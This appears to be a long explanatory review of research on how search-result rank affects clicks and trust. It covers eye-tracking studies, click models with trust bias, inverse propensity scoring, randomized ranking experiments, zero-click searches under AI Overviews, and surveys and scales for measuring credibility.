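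Rank still had the largest influence overall because its effect added up over the seven steps from the top to the bottom of the list. When Unkel and Haas allowed for interactions between the cues, reputation was the only cue that affected the first click by itself. Balanced snippets helped only when they came from a reputable site. Reputation might also work through habit, because students were slightly more likely to click on news media they often used.

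Unkel and Haas offer three explanations for the strong effect of rank on clicks. First, credibility may be a secondary concern when people choose results. Second, people may take a high rank as a sign of credibility. Third, the students may not have cared much about their choices, since a bad one had no consequences for them. Only the second explanation would mean that rank raises trust. The researchers couldn't tell which was right because they recorded clicks in this study, not credibility ratings. They collected ratings in a separate study.

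Kammerer and Gerjets came closer to measuring trust. They first gave 24 students search results, in random order, about two treatments for Bechterew's disease, a chronic inflammation of the spine, and asked them to order the results by how trustworthy they expected the pages to be. The students ranked official institutions and specialist media highest, and companies and forums mostly near the bottom. The researchers then showed 40 other students a list of nine results for each treatment, with either the most or the least trustworthy at the top, and asked them to advise a fictitious friend.

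Students looked at 5.3 results before their first click when the least trustworthy results came first, compared with 2.9 when the most trustworthy came first. With the least trustworthy first, they also opened fewer of the three most trustworthy results on each page (an average of 1.5 instead of 2.5) and afterwards listed fewer arguments from those pages (4.0 instead of 5.9). They still opened the good, middling and poor sources about equally often, so they didn't follow rank blindly.

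The researchers then repeated the experiment with another 40 students, showing the results in a grid of three rows and three columns instead of a list. The order now made no significant difference. Students opened about 2.3 of the three most trustworthy results whether these were in the top row or the bottom one, and listed about 5.5 arguments from them either way. So students like these could recognise the better sources, but the list had led them to choose worse ones.

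This could be because a list encourages people to start at the top and stop early, or because people take rank in a list as a sign of quality and a grid doesn't make the ranking clear. Kammerer and Gerjets leave the question open. None of their students both saw the results in a meaningful order and judged their trustworthiness.

### What gaze adds to clicks

Eye-tracking can rule out the possibility that a person didn't click a result because she never saw it, but it is much less good at showing what she thought of it. The trackers of the period were accurate to about one degree of visual angle, which Granka and colleagues calculate as 32 to 53 pixels on a typical 17-inch monitor, while a line of text is about 10 pixels high. A researcher could therefore tell which result a student was looking at, but not reliably whether she was reading the address line, where the name of the source usually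 is. Researchers also set different minimums for a fixation, from 50 milliseconds in the German replication to 100 in Guan and Cutrell's experiment, so a result may count as seen without the person having read it.

Longer looks are hard to interpret too. Students looked longer at reversed pages, which Schultheiß and colleagues attributed to uncertainty. Guan and Cutrell's participants lingered on the best result, which suggests interest. A searcher who spends four seconds on a recipe blog's snippet may be impressed by it or wondering who wrote it.

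Small samples make it hard to say how large any of these effects are for people in general. If four of the five students who saw reversed pages at Cornell had clicked at an average rank of 3, and the fifth had read everything and clicked at an average of 8, the group's average would be 4, almost exactly what the researchers found. Granka and colleagues describe research that divides searchers in a similar way, into "economic" ones, who click the first result that seems relevant, and "exhaustive" ones, who look at several before choosing. Nearly all the participants were also students, and the Cornell researchers thought theirs were more experienced than average. The effect of position on clicks is still believable, because it appears in every experiment here that used an ordinary list, including the one with 247 people, but its size varies a great deal.

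Two people can look at and click on the same results but trust different ones, so adding participants would not solve the problem of measuring trust. For example, someone who believes the recipe blog and someone who trusts the food safety agency more could each look at both results for two seconds and then open the blog. Kammerer and Gerjets recommended combining behavioural data with interviews, or with scales on which users rate each result for relevance, trustworthiness or popularity.

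## Click logs and the models fitted to them

An eye-tracking study covers a few dozen people, while a search engine's log can cover millions of searches. But the log contains only the results shown, their order and the clicks, not where anyone looked. Researchers fill this gap with click models, which are formulas for the chance that someone clicks a given result at a given rank. Search companies fit these models to their logs to work out which results people find relevant, then use the answers to train their ranking software.

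Some click models include a term for the "trust bias" that the Cornell researchers described, but this term measures something narrower than trust across millions of people.

### The position-based model

In the position-based model, a person clicks a result if she examines it and it is relevant to her:

P(click) = θₖ × γ

Here θₖ (theta) is the probability that she examines the result at rank *k*, and γ (gamma) is the probability that the result is relevant. Each result has its own γ, which stays the same at every rank. With a γ of 0.4, the food agency's page has a click rate of 0.40 at rank 1 if everyone looks there, and 0.10 at rank 5 if only a quarter of people do.

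Engineers can estimate θ by shuffling results. If the average click rate in the shuffled lists is 0.30 at rank 1 and 0.15 at rank 3, the model implies that half as many people examine rank 3 as rank 1. *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes two methods that leave most of the list alone. One swaps rank 1 with one other rank, and the other swaps neighbouring results and multiplies the click-rate ratios down the list.

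Inverse propensity scoring corrects the clicks at each rank by dividing them by θ, the probability that people examine that rank. Ten clicks at a rank that only a quarter of people examine count as forty. The correction works if, as the model assumes, people click the top result more only because they are more likely to see it. Under this assumption, someone who has looked at a result is equally likely to click it at any rank, so its rank doesn't change what she thinks of it.

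### The cascade model

Craswell, Taylor and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested several explanations for why higher-ranked results get more clicks. They altered the order of results on a major search engine and recorded how the clicks changed. Simple position models did not fit well, including one in which some people click rank 1 indiscriminately and one in which attention declines down the page. The cascade model, in which people read from the top, click the first worthwhile result and stop there, best explained clicks at the early ranks.

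In the cascade model, the chance of a click at rank *k* is the γ of the result there, multiplied by (1 − γ) for each result above it. If a result has a γ of 0.5 and sits at rank 2, its click rate depends on what is at rank 1:

- If the first result has a γ of 0.8, only 20% of people read on, and the second result's click rate is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.
- If the first result has a γ of 0.2, 80% read on, and the click rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

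The position-based model would predict the same click rate in both cases. The satisficing example, in which every result satisfied 70% of readers, is a cascade with the same γ throughout.

The basic cascade model allows only one click per search and doesn't describe people who jump around the list, as many of the eye-tracked students did. Some later models let people continue after a click, and another makes examination depend on where the previous click was as well as on rank.

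The cascade result bears on trust because Craswell and colleagues rejected a model in which some people click the first result whatever it is. Of their hypotheses, that model is the closest to blind faith in the top result.

### Adding trust bias

Agarwal and colleagues, who worked at Cornell and Google, thought the position-based model was missing something. If people expect the engine to put relevant results first, they may overestimate a result near the top even after looking at it. The researchers therefore separated a result's true relevance from its perceived relevance, and added two probabilities for each rank:

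- ε⁺ₖ (epsilon plus) is the chance that someone who examines a relevant result at rank *k* perceives it as relevant and clicks it.
- ε⁻ₖ (epsilon minus) is the chance that someone who examines an irrelevant result at rank *k* wrongly perceives it as relevant and clicks it.

The click probability then becomes:

P(click) = θₖ × [ε⁺ₖ × γ + ε⁻ₖ × (1 − γ)]

If ε⁺ is 1 and ε⁻ is 0 at every rank, people never misjudge a result and the formula reduces to the position-based model. If ε⁻ is higher near the top, irrelevant results get extra clicks there, which the researchers call trust bias.

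Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, rearranged the formula into a shorter one:

P(click) = αₖ × γ + βₖ, where αₖ = θₖ × (ε⁺ₖ − ε⁻ₖ) and βₖ = θₖ × ε⁻ₖ

At any given rank, the click rate is a straight-line function of relevance, where β is the click rate of a completely irrelevant result and α is how much higher the rate is for a completely relevant one.

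### What Google's logs showed

Agarwal and colleagues fitted their model to two weeks of searches from May 2018. The searches came from ordinary Gmail users, ordinary Google Drive users and a group of more active Gmail users, and each dataset contained millions of queries with five or six results per query. The results appeared in a box while the person typed, and the box closed after one click. The researchers discarded every search that ended without a click.

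The trust-bias model predicted clicks in the second week better than the position-based model did, improving log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by 3.2% to 4.8% depending on the dataset. The estimates of ε⁺ were close to 1 at all five ranks, so people who saw a relevant result seldom passed it over. Those of ε⁻ were much higher at the top than lower down, especially in Google Drive, so most of the errors were clicks on irrelevant results near the top.

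The researchers also tested the model on live Gmail searches, with about 100 million queries for each version. Ranking software trained with the trust-bias correction raised the share of searches that led to a click by 0.33%, compared with software trained with a correction based on randomly swapped results. The position-based model fitted to ordinary logs gained 0.26%, within the margin of error.

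These results show that the formula is useful for ranking email, but the setting makes them poor evidence about whether rank affects belief. Someone searching their own Drive for last year's budget isn't wondering whether the spreadsheet is honest, since they may well have written it. If they open the wrong file because it was at the top, they probably expected Drive to put the right one first, or thought a wrong click would waste only a few seconds. Accidental clicks on the top result would also raise ε⁻. So trust bias can be substantial even when the source's honesty is hardly in question.

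### Two explanations for the same clicks

In the trust-bias formula, clicks can fall with rank because fewer people look at the lower results or because those who do look judge them less generously. The same click rates can fit either explanation.

Take a result with a γ of 0.4 whose click rate is 0.40 at rank 1 and 0.20 at rank 3. One analyst assumes that everyone examines rank 1, half of people examine rank 3, and nobody misjudges anything. Another assumes that everyone examines both ranks, but that ε⁺ and ε⁻ are 0.7 and 0.2 at rank 1, and 0.5 and 0 at rank 3. Both match the clicks exactly. A less relevant result, with a γ of 0.1, separates them:

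| Result | Rank | Examination only | Trust bias only |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.4 | 1 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 | 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.40 |
| γ = 0.4 | 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.20 |
| γ = 0.1 | 1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.25 |
| γ = 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.05 |

The analysts can find out which of them is wrong without knowing γ. If only examination mattered, every result would get twice as many clicks at rank 1 as at rank 3. Under trust bias, the less relevant result gets five times as many, so a log in which enough results have appeared at both ranks can rule out the examination-only explanation.

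At rank 3, though, the two explanations predict the same click rate for each of the two results, and they would for any other. If half of people look and all of them click a relevant result, its click rate is the same as if everyone looks and half of them click. Vardasbi and colleagues point out that clicks depend only on the products θ × ε⁺ and θ × ε⁻, so an engineer needs to estimate only these. But clicks alone can't show how much of a product comes from looking and how much from judging. The flat ε⁺ that Agarwal and colleagues reported is therefore less certain than it seems, because an explanation in which fewer people looked and a larger share of them clicked would have fitted the log equally well. It is safer to conclude that the click rate of irrelevant results, relative to that of relevant ones, is higher near the top than lower down.

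Shuffling doesn't solve this problem. Agarwal and colleagues note that randomized data can't supply the trust-bias parameters in the way it supplies θ for the simpler model. Averaging a shuffled log gives one click rate per rank, and the trust-bias model has three unknowns at each rank. The researchers used a procedure called expectation-maximization instead:

1. Start with guesses for θ, ε⁺, ε⁻ and the relevance of each result.
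2. Use the guesses and the recorded clicks to calculate how likely it is that someone examined each result, and that the result was relevant.
3. Update the guesses to fit those probabilities, using decision trees to predict relevance from features such as those the ranking software already uses.
4. Repeat until the guesses stop changing.

So even the "true" relevance in the model is inferred from clicks and features. Nobody asked the users whether they thought a result was relevant or whether they believed it. If 20% of people who look at an irrelevant recipe blog at rank 1 click it anyway, ε⁻ is 0.2 at that rank. It would be 0.2 whether they all thought the blogger was an expert on food poisoning or all doubted that she was and wanted to see what she had written. Neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Vardasbi and colleagues collected credibility ratings that could tell the two cases apart.

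### Why reweighting cannot remove trust bias

If trust bias exists, it also undermines inverse propensity scoring, the usual way of correcting clicks for rank. This method multiplies every click at a given rank by a fixed number. Vardasbi and colleagues proved that no choice of numbers can remove trust bias, except in special cases that they say never arise in practice.

Their proof uses a single query with two results, one at rank 1 and one lower down. If the results are equally relevant, their corrected clicks should be equal, whatever that level of relevance is. The weight for the lower rank therefore has to make up exactly for the top result's extra clicks. With the trust-bias numbers in the table, the top result gets 2 times as many clicks as the one at rank 3 if both have a γ of 0.4, and 5 times as many if both have a γ of 0.1. For two completely relevant results, the ratio is 0.7 /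 0.5 = 1.4. No single weight can equal 2, 5 and 1.4, and the engineers can't pick the right one for each result without already knowing its relevance.

Using the wrong weight can put results in the wrong order. Suppose engineers count each click at rank 3 twice, which is correct for results with a γ of 0.4. A result with a γ of 0.1 at rank 1 scores 0.25. A better result, with a γ of 0.2, gets a click rate of 0.10 at rank 3, so it scores 0.20 and the software would keep the worse result on top.

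Agarwal and colleagues had tried to avoid this by also multiplying each click by ε⁺ / (ε⁺ + ε⁻), which estimates the chance that the clicked result was relevant. But the weight is still fixed for each rank, so the proof applies to it too. Vardasbi and colleagues instead subtract β, the click rate that even an irrelevant result would get at that rank, from the observed click rate, and then divide by α. At rank 1 in the table, β is 0.2 and α is 0.5, so the click rates of 0.40 and 0.25 become (0.40 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.4 and (0.25 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.1, the correct values of γ.

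They tested the method on two public sets of queries and results, using clicks simulated with Agarwal and colleagues' formula. Such a test can show that the correction works if people click as the formula predicts, but not whether people actually click that way.

To infer trust from clicks, a researcher would have to remove the clicks that come from rank alone, and the remainder would still be an estimate of relevance rather than trust.

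### Randomized rankings in real use

Experiments on working websites avoid some of these modelling difficulties because they show directly what happens when the same item appears at different ranks. Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, analysed ten million recommendations of academic articles, shown in lists of six, about half of them shuffled. In shuffled lists, users of Sowiport, a digital library, clicked the top recommendation 0.189% of the time, which is 53% more than if rank had made no difference. For JabRef, a reference manager, the rate for the top recommendation was 1.276%, or 87% more.

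Users still responded to quality. When the shuffle put the most relevant article at a given rank on Sowiport, the click rate at that rank rose by an average of 29%. Articles chosen at random from the whole collection had a click rate of 0.012%, about a tenth of the rate for Sowiport's ordinary recommendations. Collins and colleagues concluded that users notice bad recommendations and mostly ignore them. They suggested that when several items look about equally relevant, people may click a high one because it is more convenient, which would produce a strong effect of rank without any difference in trust.

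A purchase is better evidence of trust than a click, because the buyer risks money. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, studied 166,036 hotel searches on the travel site Expedia from November 2012 to June 2013. In about a third of them, Expedia had listed the hotels in random order. Each step down the list lowered a hotel's chance of a click by about 0.19 percentage points. Hotels in the top five positions were about 6 percentage points more likely to be clicked than those below position 20.

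In the randomly ordered lists, though, a hotel's rank made practically no difference to whether people booked it once they had clicked it. They booked after about 7% of clicks, and the estimated difference in that rate between the top five positions and those below 20 was 0.01 percentage points, with a margin of error of about half a point either way. In Expedia's own ranking, people were more likely to book the higher hotels after clicking them, presumably because Expedia had put the more suitable hotels first.

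Ursu also used the *Power of Rankings* data to test whether people click highly ranked hotels because they expect them to be better. Expedia often reserved positions 5, 11, 17 and 23 for "opaque offers", which advertise an unnamed hotel at a discount. An offer in position 5 pushes the fifth hotel down to position 6 but leaves it fifth among the hotels. People were less likely to click a hotel that an offer had pushed down. Ursu concluded that rank affects clicks through the effort of searching, not through expectations of quality. The test assumes that customers judge quality by a hotel's order among the other hotels. If they judge it by position on the page, an offer would also lower their expectations of the hotels below it.

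The flat booking rate is some of the best behavioural evidence that rank doesn't change trust, but there are reasons for caution:

- **Different people click at different ranks.** Someone who scrolls to position 20 and clicks may be keener to book than someone who casually clicks the first hotel. If so, keen customers lower down could hide a boost in trust at the top, though the two effects would have to cancel out almost exactly.
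- **The hotel's own page has more information.** After clicking, customers see more photographs and reviews. These could override any impression that the rank had made.
- **The sample is selective.** Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and included more searches that ended in a booking than actually occurred. This doesn't stop researchers comparing positions within the random lists, but the overall booking rates of the random and ordinary lists aren't comparable.

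Hotel listings also show prices, stars and review scores, so customers may have little need for rank as a cue. Someone looking for medical advice sees fewer such signals. The published version of *The Power of Rankings* (2018) reports the same pattern, and estimates that moving a hotel by one position affects customers as much as a $1.92 change in price.

### Searches that end without a click

Even a perfect model of who clicks would leave out the people who don't click. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (Oosterhuis, 2023) describes this as the characteristic problem of click data, because a result that people rejected looks the same in the log as one they never saw.

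People may also have believed the result and had no reason to click, like the woman who looked up cooked rice. Suppose an engine shows the food agency's result to 1,000 people with her question. Of these, 900 read the snippet, 850 get their answer from it, and 50 click through for more detail, so the click rate is 5%. An engineer who knows that 90% of people examine that position would calculate a γ of 0.05 / 0.9, or about 0.06. The engineer would conclude that the page is almost irrelevant, even though nearly everyone who read the snippet trusted it enough to act on it.

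About 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a visit to another website, according to figures from the research firm SparkToro reported in UCLA Anderson Review. The share was 49% in 2019 and 60% in 2024, according to The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026), so it was rising well before Google began putting AI-generated answers at the top of the page. Earlier features, such as panels that answer a question directly, had already reduced the need to click. Some people who didn't click will have given up or tried another query without finding what they wanted.

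AI Overviews, the summaries that Google introduced in 2024, seem to have accelerated the change. Estimates of how often they appear vary with the date and the queries. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a sample of 5,000 real users' queries in December 2025 and got an AI Overview for 51.5% of them.

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) used browsing records from 900 US adults for March 2025 to measure what people do when they see an AI Overview. Overviews appeared in about 18% of searches. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits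 to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to pages without.

The comparison is observational. Google tends to show Overviews for long queries and questions, and people might click less after those anyway. Chapekis and colleagues found that the differences remained after they controlled for these features of the query and for each person's habits. They reconstructed the pages by running the searches again in April, so some may have differed from what people had seen. PPC Land reported that Google called the method flawed and the queries unrepresentative when Pew first published the findings in July 2025.

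A randomized experiment has since found a similar effect. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Saharsh Agarwal (not the Agarwal of the trust-bias model) and Ananya Sen recruited 1,065 US adults, who installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95% of participants reported no change to the page or weren't sure. On searches that would have triggered an Overview, people who could see it clicked 0.38 outside links per search, while people who couldn't clicked 0.61. The share of these searches with no outside click was 72% with Overviews and 54% without. On other searches, the groups behaved almost identically. In a later analysis, which they summarised for the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in clicks at 39.8%.

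On searches where the Overview would appear at the top of the page, the first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search with the Overview shown and 0.23 with it hidden. The page behind the link was the same in both cases, and random assignment made the two groups comparable. The difference is more likely to have arisen because people who had read the Overview no longer needed to visit the page, or didn't look as far down, than because they trusted the page less.

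The sources that an Overview cites are even harder to judge by their clicks. In December 2026, Google began showing website owners the clicks they get from its AI features. Google says that half of the sites that regularly appear in those features have a higher click rate there than in search overall. Most of the sites checked in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) did not have a higher rate, and *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports a similarly low result for ten sites. People may rarely click a cited source because they distrust it, because they never noticed the citation, or because seeing the food agency's name beside the answer satisfied them.

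## Surveys and early credibility ratings of search results

Whether someone clicked a result doesn't show whether they believed it, so researchers have asked people directly, through interviews, surveys about search engines in general, and rating scales for individual results. But few of the early studies both changed a result's rank and asked how credible it was.

### What students said while they searched

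In 2007, Hargittai and colleagues gave their 102 Chicago students a dozen things to look up, with a researcher sitting beside them. The tasks ranged from finding a map of Charles Darwin's voyage to helping a friend whose condom had broken at midnight on a Friday. The students talked as they worked, and nobody told them that the researchers were interested in credibility.

More than a quarter of the students said they had chosen a site because the search engine listed it first. When a researcher asked one student what website she was on, she said, "Oh, I don't know. The first thing that came up." About 10% commented on a site's author or the author's credentials, but none of them went on to check, even when they said they ought to. The researchers concluded that the students trusted their search engine so much that they felt no need to find out who had written a page.

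*Young people give Google, other top brand search results too much credibility* (White, 2010), a university press release, quotes Hargittai describing what many students think: "Google placed it number one, so, of course it's credible." Rank would raise trust if students reasoned this way, but the sentence is Hargittai's summary, and the students quoted in the published article gave a different reason for preferring the top results. One usually clicked the first thing she saw, and described Google's sponsored links as "the most relevant to what I'm looking for". Another thought the most visited site came first and was therefore probably the most relevant. Neither said the top site was more honest or better informed.

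The students' failure to check authors is also weak evidence of trust. Someone who needs a map of Darwin's voyage can recognize one without knowing who made it, and loses little if it contains errors. The students also saw the results in Google's real order, so the first result was often a good one.

Students also used other cues. Some trusted addresses ending in ".edu" or ".gov", and one said he would trust WebMD if it came up. Almost half checked what they had found against another site during the session. One student didn't think that appearing in Google's results was enough to make a source credible. She preferred Microsoft's advice on writing a résumé to whatever Google might find, which "may not be as professional".

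### What people say and what they do

People's descriptions of their own habits are often wrong. On a questionnaire before the sessions, the same students rated how often they looked for other sources to confirm information, averaging 3.5 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). Hargittai and colleagues found no relationship between the questionnaire answers and what the students did in the sessions.

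*The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* (Walther, Wang and Loh, 2004) describes a similar gap between what people said and did in a study of health searches by Eysenbach and Köhler. Participants said they would believe a site more if it had a scientific source or gave its owner's credentials. But when the researchers watched them search, participants almost entirely ignored these signs and relied on the search engine's order. Their median visit to a site lasted 37 seconds, and they could recall which domain their information had come from in only 23% of cases. Participants who couldn't recall the domain probably hadn't thought much about whether the source was reliable.

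In the German dissertation *Suchen, finden*, Tremel (2010) argues that asking people directly about credibility distorts their answers, partly because they say what they think will make them look good. Tremel therefore disguised the purpose of the experiment and watched people look up facts on a simulated search engine. According to Haas and Unkel, in *Glaubwürdigkeit und Selektion von Suchergebnissen*, credibility had much less influence than rank on the choices of Tremel's participants, who departed from the given order mainly when especially untrustworthy results were at the top.

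This method avoids the problem of people trying to look careful, but the researcher again has to infer trust from people's choices. Tremel had a separate group judge how credible the results were, so the experiment can show that searchers chose results others found doubtful, but not that the searchers believed them.

### Surveys of trust in search engines

For *Misplaced trust?*, Schultheiß and Lewandowski surveyed a representative sample of 2,012 German internet users aged 16 to 69 in early 2020. They asked how far participants agreed with two statements about Google. The table combines the two positive answers and the two negative ones.

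| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google is a fair and unbiased source of information | 34.2% | 38.4% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| The information I find through Google is correct and trustworthy | 46.0% | 44.3% | 7.3% | 2.4% |

More participants trusted the information they found than agreed that Google was fair and unbiased. At least 12% trusted the information without agreeing that Google was fair and unbiased, so their trust didn't depend on a good opinion of the company.

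Earlier American surveys found more trust. Hargittai and colleagues cite a 2005 Pew survey in which 68% of internet users called search engines a fair and unbiased source of information. Schultheiß and Lewandowski cite a 2012 survey in which 73% trusted all or most of the information they found through search engines. We can't conclude that trust fell, because the surveys differ in country and wording, and the German one offered a neutral option that many people chose.

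In a 2019 survey covering countries on several continents, also cited in *Misplaced trust?*, 33% of people said they mostly trusted the news they found through search engines, while 42% trusted news in general. So people asked in general terms don't seem to think that finding news through a search engine makes it more credible. All these surveys predate Google's AI Overviews, and answers might differ for results pages that begin with a generated summary.

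### Trust and knowledge of how search works

Schultheiß and Lewandowski also tested whether people could tell which results a website's owner could influence, either by paying Google or through search engine optimisation. Optimisation means designing a page to rank higher, for example by using certain keywords. Participants saw screenshots of results pages for searches like "tax return help". They first marked the results that owners could influence by paying, then the results that owners could influence through optimisation.

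The score was the number of correct marks minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of results they should have marked. Someone who correctly marked eight of ten ordinary results but also marked two advertisements would score (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. People who mainly used Google averaged 0.51 for paid results and 0.09 for results open to optimisation. Users of other search engines did slightly better, with 0.56 and 0.17.

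People who trusted Google more tended to score lower, but the relationship was weak. The strongest of the four correlations was 0.20, where 1 would mean that the order of people's trust predicted the order of their scores perfectly. Schultheiß and Lewandowski suggest that people who know little about search engines see no reason to distrust Google, but point out that their survey can't show what causes what.

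People who overestimate their knowledge are unlikely to correct it. In an earlier survey that Schultheiß and Lewandowski cite, 90.8% of users put their research skills in the top two of six grades. In a separate article in German, Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2021) report that most users, including those who rate their search skills highly, don't know enough about how optimisation and advertising affect results.

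This ignorance could make rank more persuasive. Searchers who don't know that companies pay for some of the top places, or hire specialists to reach the others, have less reason to doubt that the top result deserves its rank. The surveys don't show whether they trust it more, though, because none of these questions were about a particular result.

### Why trust in Google is not trust in a result

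Two people can trust Google equally even if rank affects only one person's trust. Suppose Anna thinks that any result on the first page has a 70% chance of being reliable. Ben gives the first result a 97% chance and each later result 6 percentage points less than the one above it, down to 43% for the tenth. Both average 70% over the page, so they might well give the same answer when asked about the information they find through Google.

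The phrase "the information I find through Google" is also ambiguous, because people choose what to read. The woman who looked up cooked rice passes over the recipe blog and believes the food safety agency. She could truthfully say that the information she finds through Google is trustworthy, because she ignores the results that aren't. Her answer would reflect her own judgement of sources at least as much as Google's ranking of them.

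People's trust in the ordering can also change without any change in how they see the sources. *Misplaced trust?* cites an experiment by Ramos and Eickhoff in which people trusted a list of results more when it came with explanations of how each search term contributed to a result's rank. The explanations covered how well the pages matched the query, not whether the publishers were honest.

### How researchers measure credibility

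Haas and Unkel's German article distinguishes the credibility of the source, the message, and the medium that carries it, so researchers asking about an individual result have to decide which to ask about. People with a strong interest in a topic are more likely to examine the message, but a search result shows only a line or two of it, so on a results page they mostly have to judge the source.

Credibility ratings may also depend on whether people see the snippet or the full page. Walther and colleagues showed 156 adults a mock-up of a health website's home page and varied its domain and whether it carried advertisements. The advertisements tended to lower the credibility of sites ending in ".org" but raise it for those ending in ".com" or ".edu". A search result would not have shown these advertisements, so people's opinion of a source might change once they opened its page.

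Older questionnaires use many questions. Walther and colleagues describe one designed for news media that has 12 items, including whether the source is fair, whether it is accurate, and whether it respects people's privacy. A later researcher cut it to five: fairness, bias, completeness, accuracy and trust. Walther and colleagues collected questions from several such scales and used statistical analysis to sort them into three groups, which they called safety, trustworthiness and dynamism.

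Long questionnaires tire people, especially if they have to rate several results. In *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues therefore used a single question, answered on a scale from 1 ("Not at all confident") to 5 ("Extremely confident"). They based this decision partly on a pilot study in which 102 people answered five questions about trust. The answers to the five questions agreed closely, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement).

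We can use that figure to estimate what a researcher loses by asking only one question. If *r* is the average correlation between any two of the five questions, alpha is approximately

α = 5*r* / (1 + 4*r*)

An alpha of 0.93 gives an *r* of about 0.73. Under the usual assumptions, about 27% of the variation in answers to one question is random error, compared with 7% for the average of all five. A study with one such question would need about 27% more participants (0.93 / 0.73 = 1.27) to be as likely to detect the same effect. The extra error doesn't systematically raise or lower ratings at any rank, and a researcher can make up for it with a larger sample.

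Trust is hard to separate from accuracy. In their first experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked how confident people were that "the result is trustworthy". These ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with ratings of accuracy, so participants barely distinguished the two. In the next two experiments, the researchers asked instead whether the information came from a trustworthy source, and defined the term. The correlations fell to 0.81 and 0.84, which the researchers took as a sign that the new wording helped.

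The wording may not be the only cause, because the researchers also replaced well-known sources with unfamiliar ones and asked each person for one rating instead of three. Even at a correlation of 0.81, the two ratings share about two thirds of their variance (0.81² = 0.66). The questions aren't necessarily at fault, since people have good reason to think that a reliable source is usually right. But if rank changed ratings of "trustworthiness", we couldn't easily tell whether people thought better of the publisher or found the claim more plausible.

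### Ratings without a results page

Haas and Unkel, who also ran the experiment on rent control and online streaming, collected credibility ratings in a separate study, *Ranking versus reputation* (2017). In it, 222 university students used prepared results pages to learn about working conditions in South Asia. The researchers varied the rank of the results and two credibility cues: the type of website (a news site, a company's site, a research institute or a private blog) and the source given in the snippet (a scientific study or a company spokesperson).

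Students gave much higher credibility ratings to results from reputable websites and to those that cited a neutral source, though the effect of the cited source depended on the type of website. But when they chose which results to open, they mainly followed rank.

The study can't show whether rank affects trust as well as clicks, because the students saw each result by itself, without a rank, when they rated its credibility. Haas and Unkel acknowledged this limitation, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues note.

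The study does make it harder to explain clicks by credibility alone. Rank influenced students' choices more than the type of website did. If students always opened the results they found most credible, a high position would have to add more credibility than the difference between, say, a private blog and a research institute, which would be a very large effect. More likely, students often opened the top results for other reasons, such as convenience, even if rank also made those results seem a little more credible.

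### How uncertain people are about snippets

A result's credibility is often hard to judge from its snippet. Kattenbeck and Elsweiler (2019), in *Understanding credibility judgements for web search snippets*, asked 105 people to judge the credibility of search results on three controversial topics and compared their answers with those of judges who had checked the facts in the sources. The participants were very uncertain, often disagreed with the judges, and were more accurate on some topics than others. There was little evidence that their existing opinions or knowledge biased them, although Metzger and Flanagin's self-confirmation shortcut would lead us to expect some bias.

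In a second study, Kattenbeck and Elsweiler asked nine people to think aloud as they made the same kind of judgement. They found ten categories of cues that people used to decide whether a result was credible. People noticed different cues in the same snippet, and often drew different conclusions from the same cue. For example, one person might be reassured that a diet study came from a large food company, because the company can afford good research, while another might suspect that the company wanted to sell something.

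People who are unsure about a source may be more open to other hints, which could include its place in the list. But they may disagree about what a high place means. If it makes some people trust a result more and others trust it less, their average rating could show no effect of rank even though rank influenced all of them.

### Evidence that rank can raise credibility

Haas and Unkel's German article cites a survey by Nakamura and colleagues in which at least some users believed that search engines sort results by credibility. For these users, a high position should work like a recommendation from Google and give the source what Lewandowski, following Tseng and Fogg, calls "reputed credibility".

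Westerwick (2013), in *Effects of Sponsorship, Web Site Design, and Google Ranking*, reports that a high search ranking indirectly influenced the credibility of online information by making the website's sponsor, the person or organisation behind it, more credible. Westerwick tested the effects of sponsor, design appeal and search ranking in a main experiment with 574 people and a follow-up with 293. People's assessment of the information depended on how credible they found the sponsor, and an attractive design couldn't make up for a sponsor with low credibility.

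The indirect effect is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the amount by which a high rank raises the sponsor's credibility and *b* is the amount by which each extra point of sponsor credibility raises the credibility of the information. To take invented numbers, if a high rank added 0.4 points to the sponsor's rating and each sponsor point added 0.5 to the information's rating, the information would gain 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points. In the rice example, a searcher who sees the recipe blog at the top thinks a little better of the blogger and therefore believes her storage times slightly more.

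Rank may also have a direct effect, *c*, that doesn't depend on the sponsor, which makes the total effect *a* × *b* + *c*. With the same numbers, the total would be zero if searchers were slightly suspicious of whatever came first and *c* was −0.2. A researcher could then correctly report an indirect effect of rank even though people believed the information no more at the top than at the bottom.

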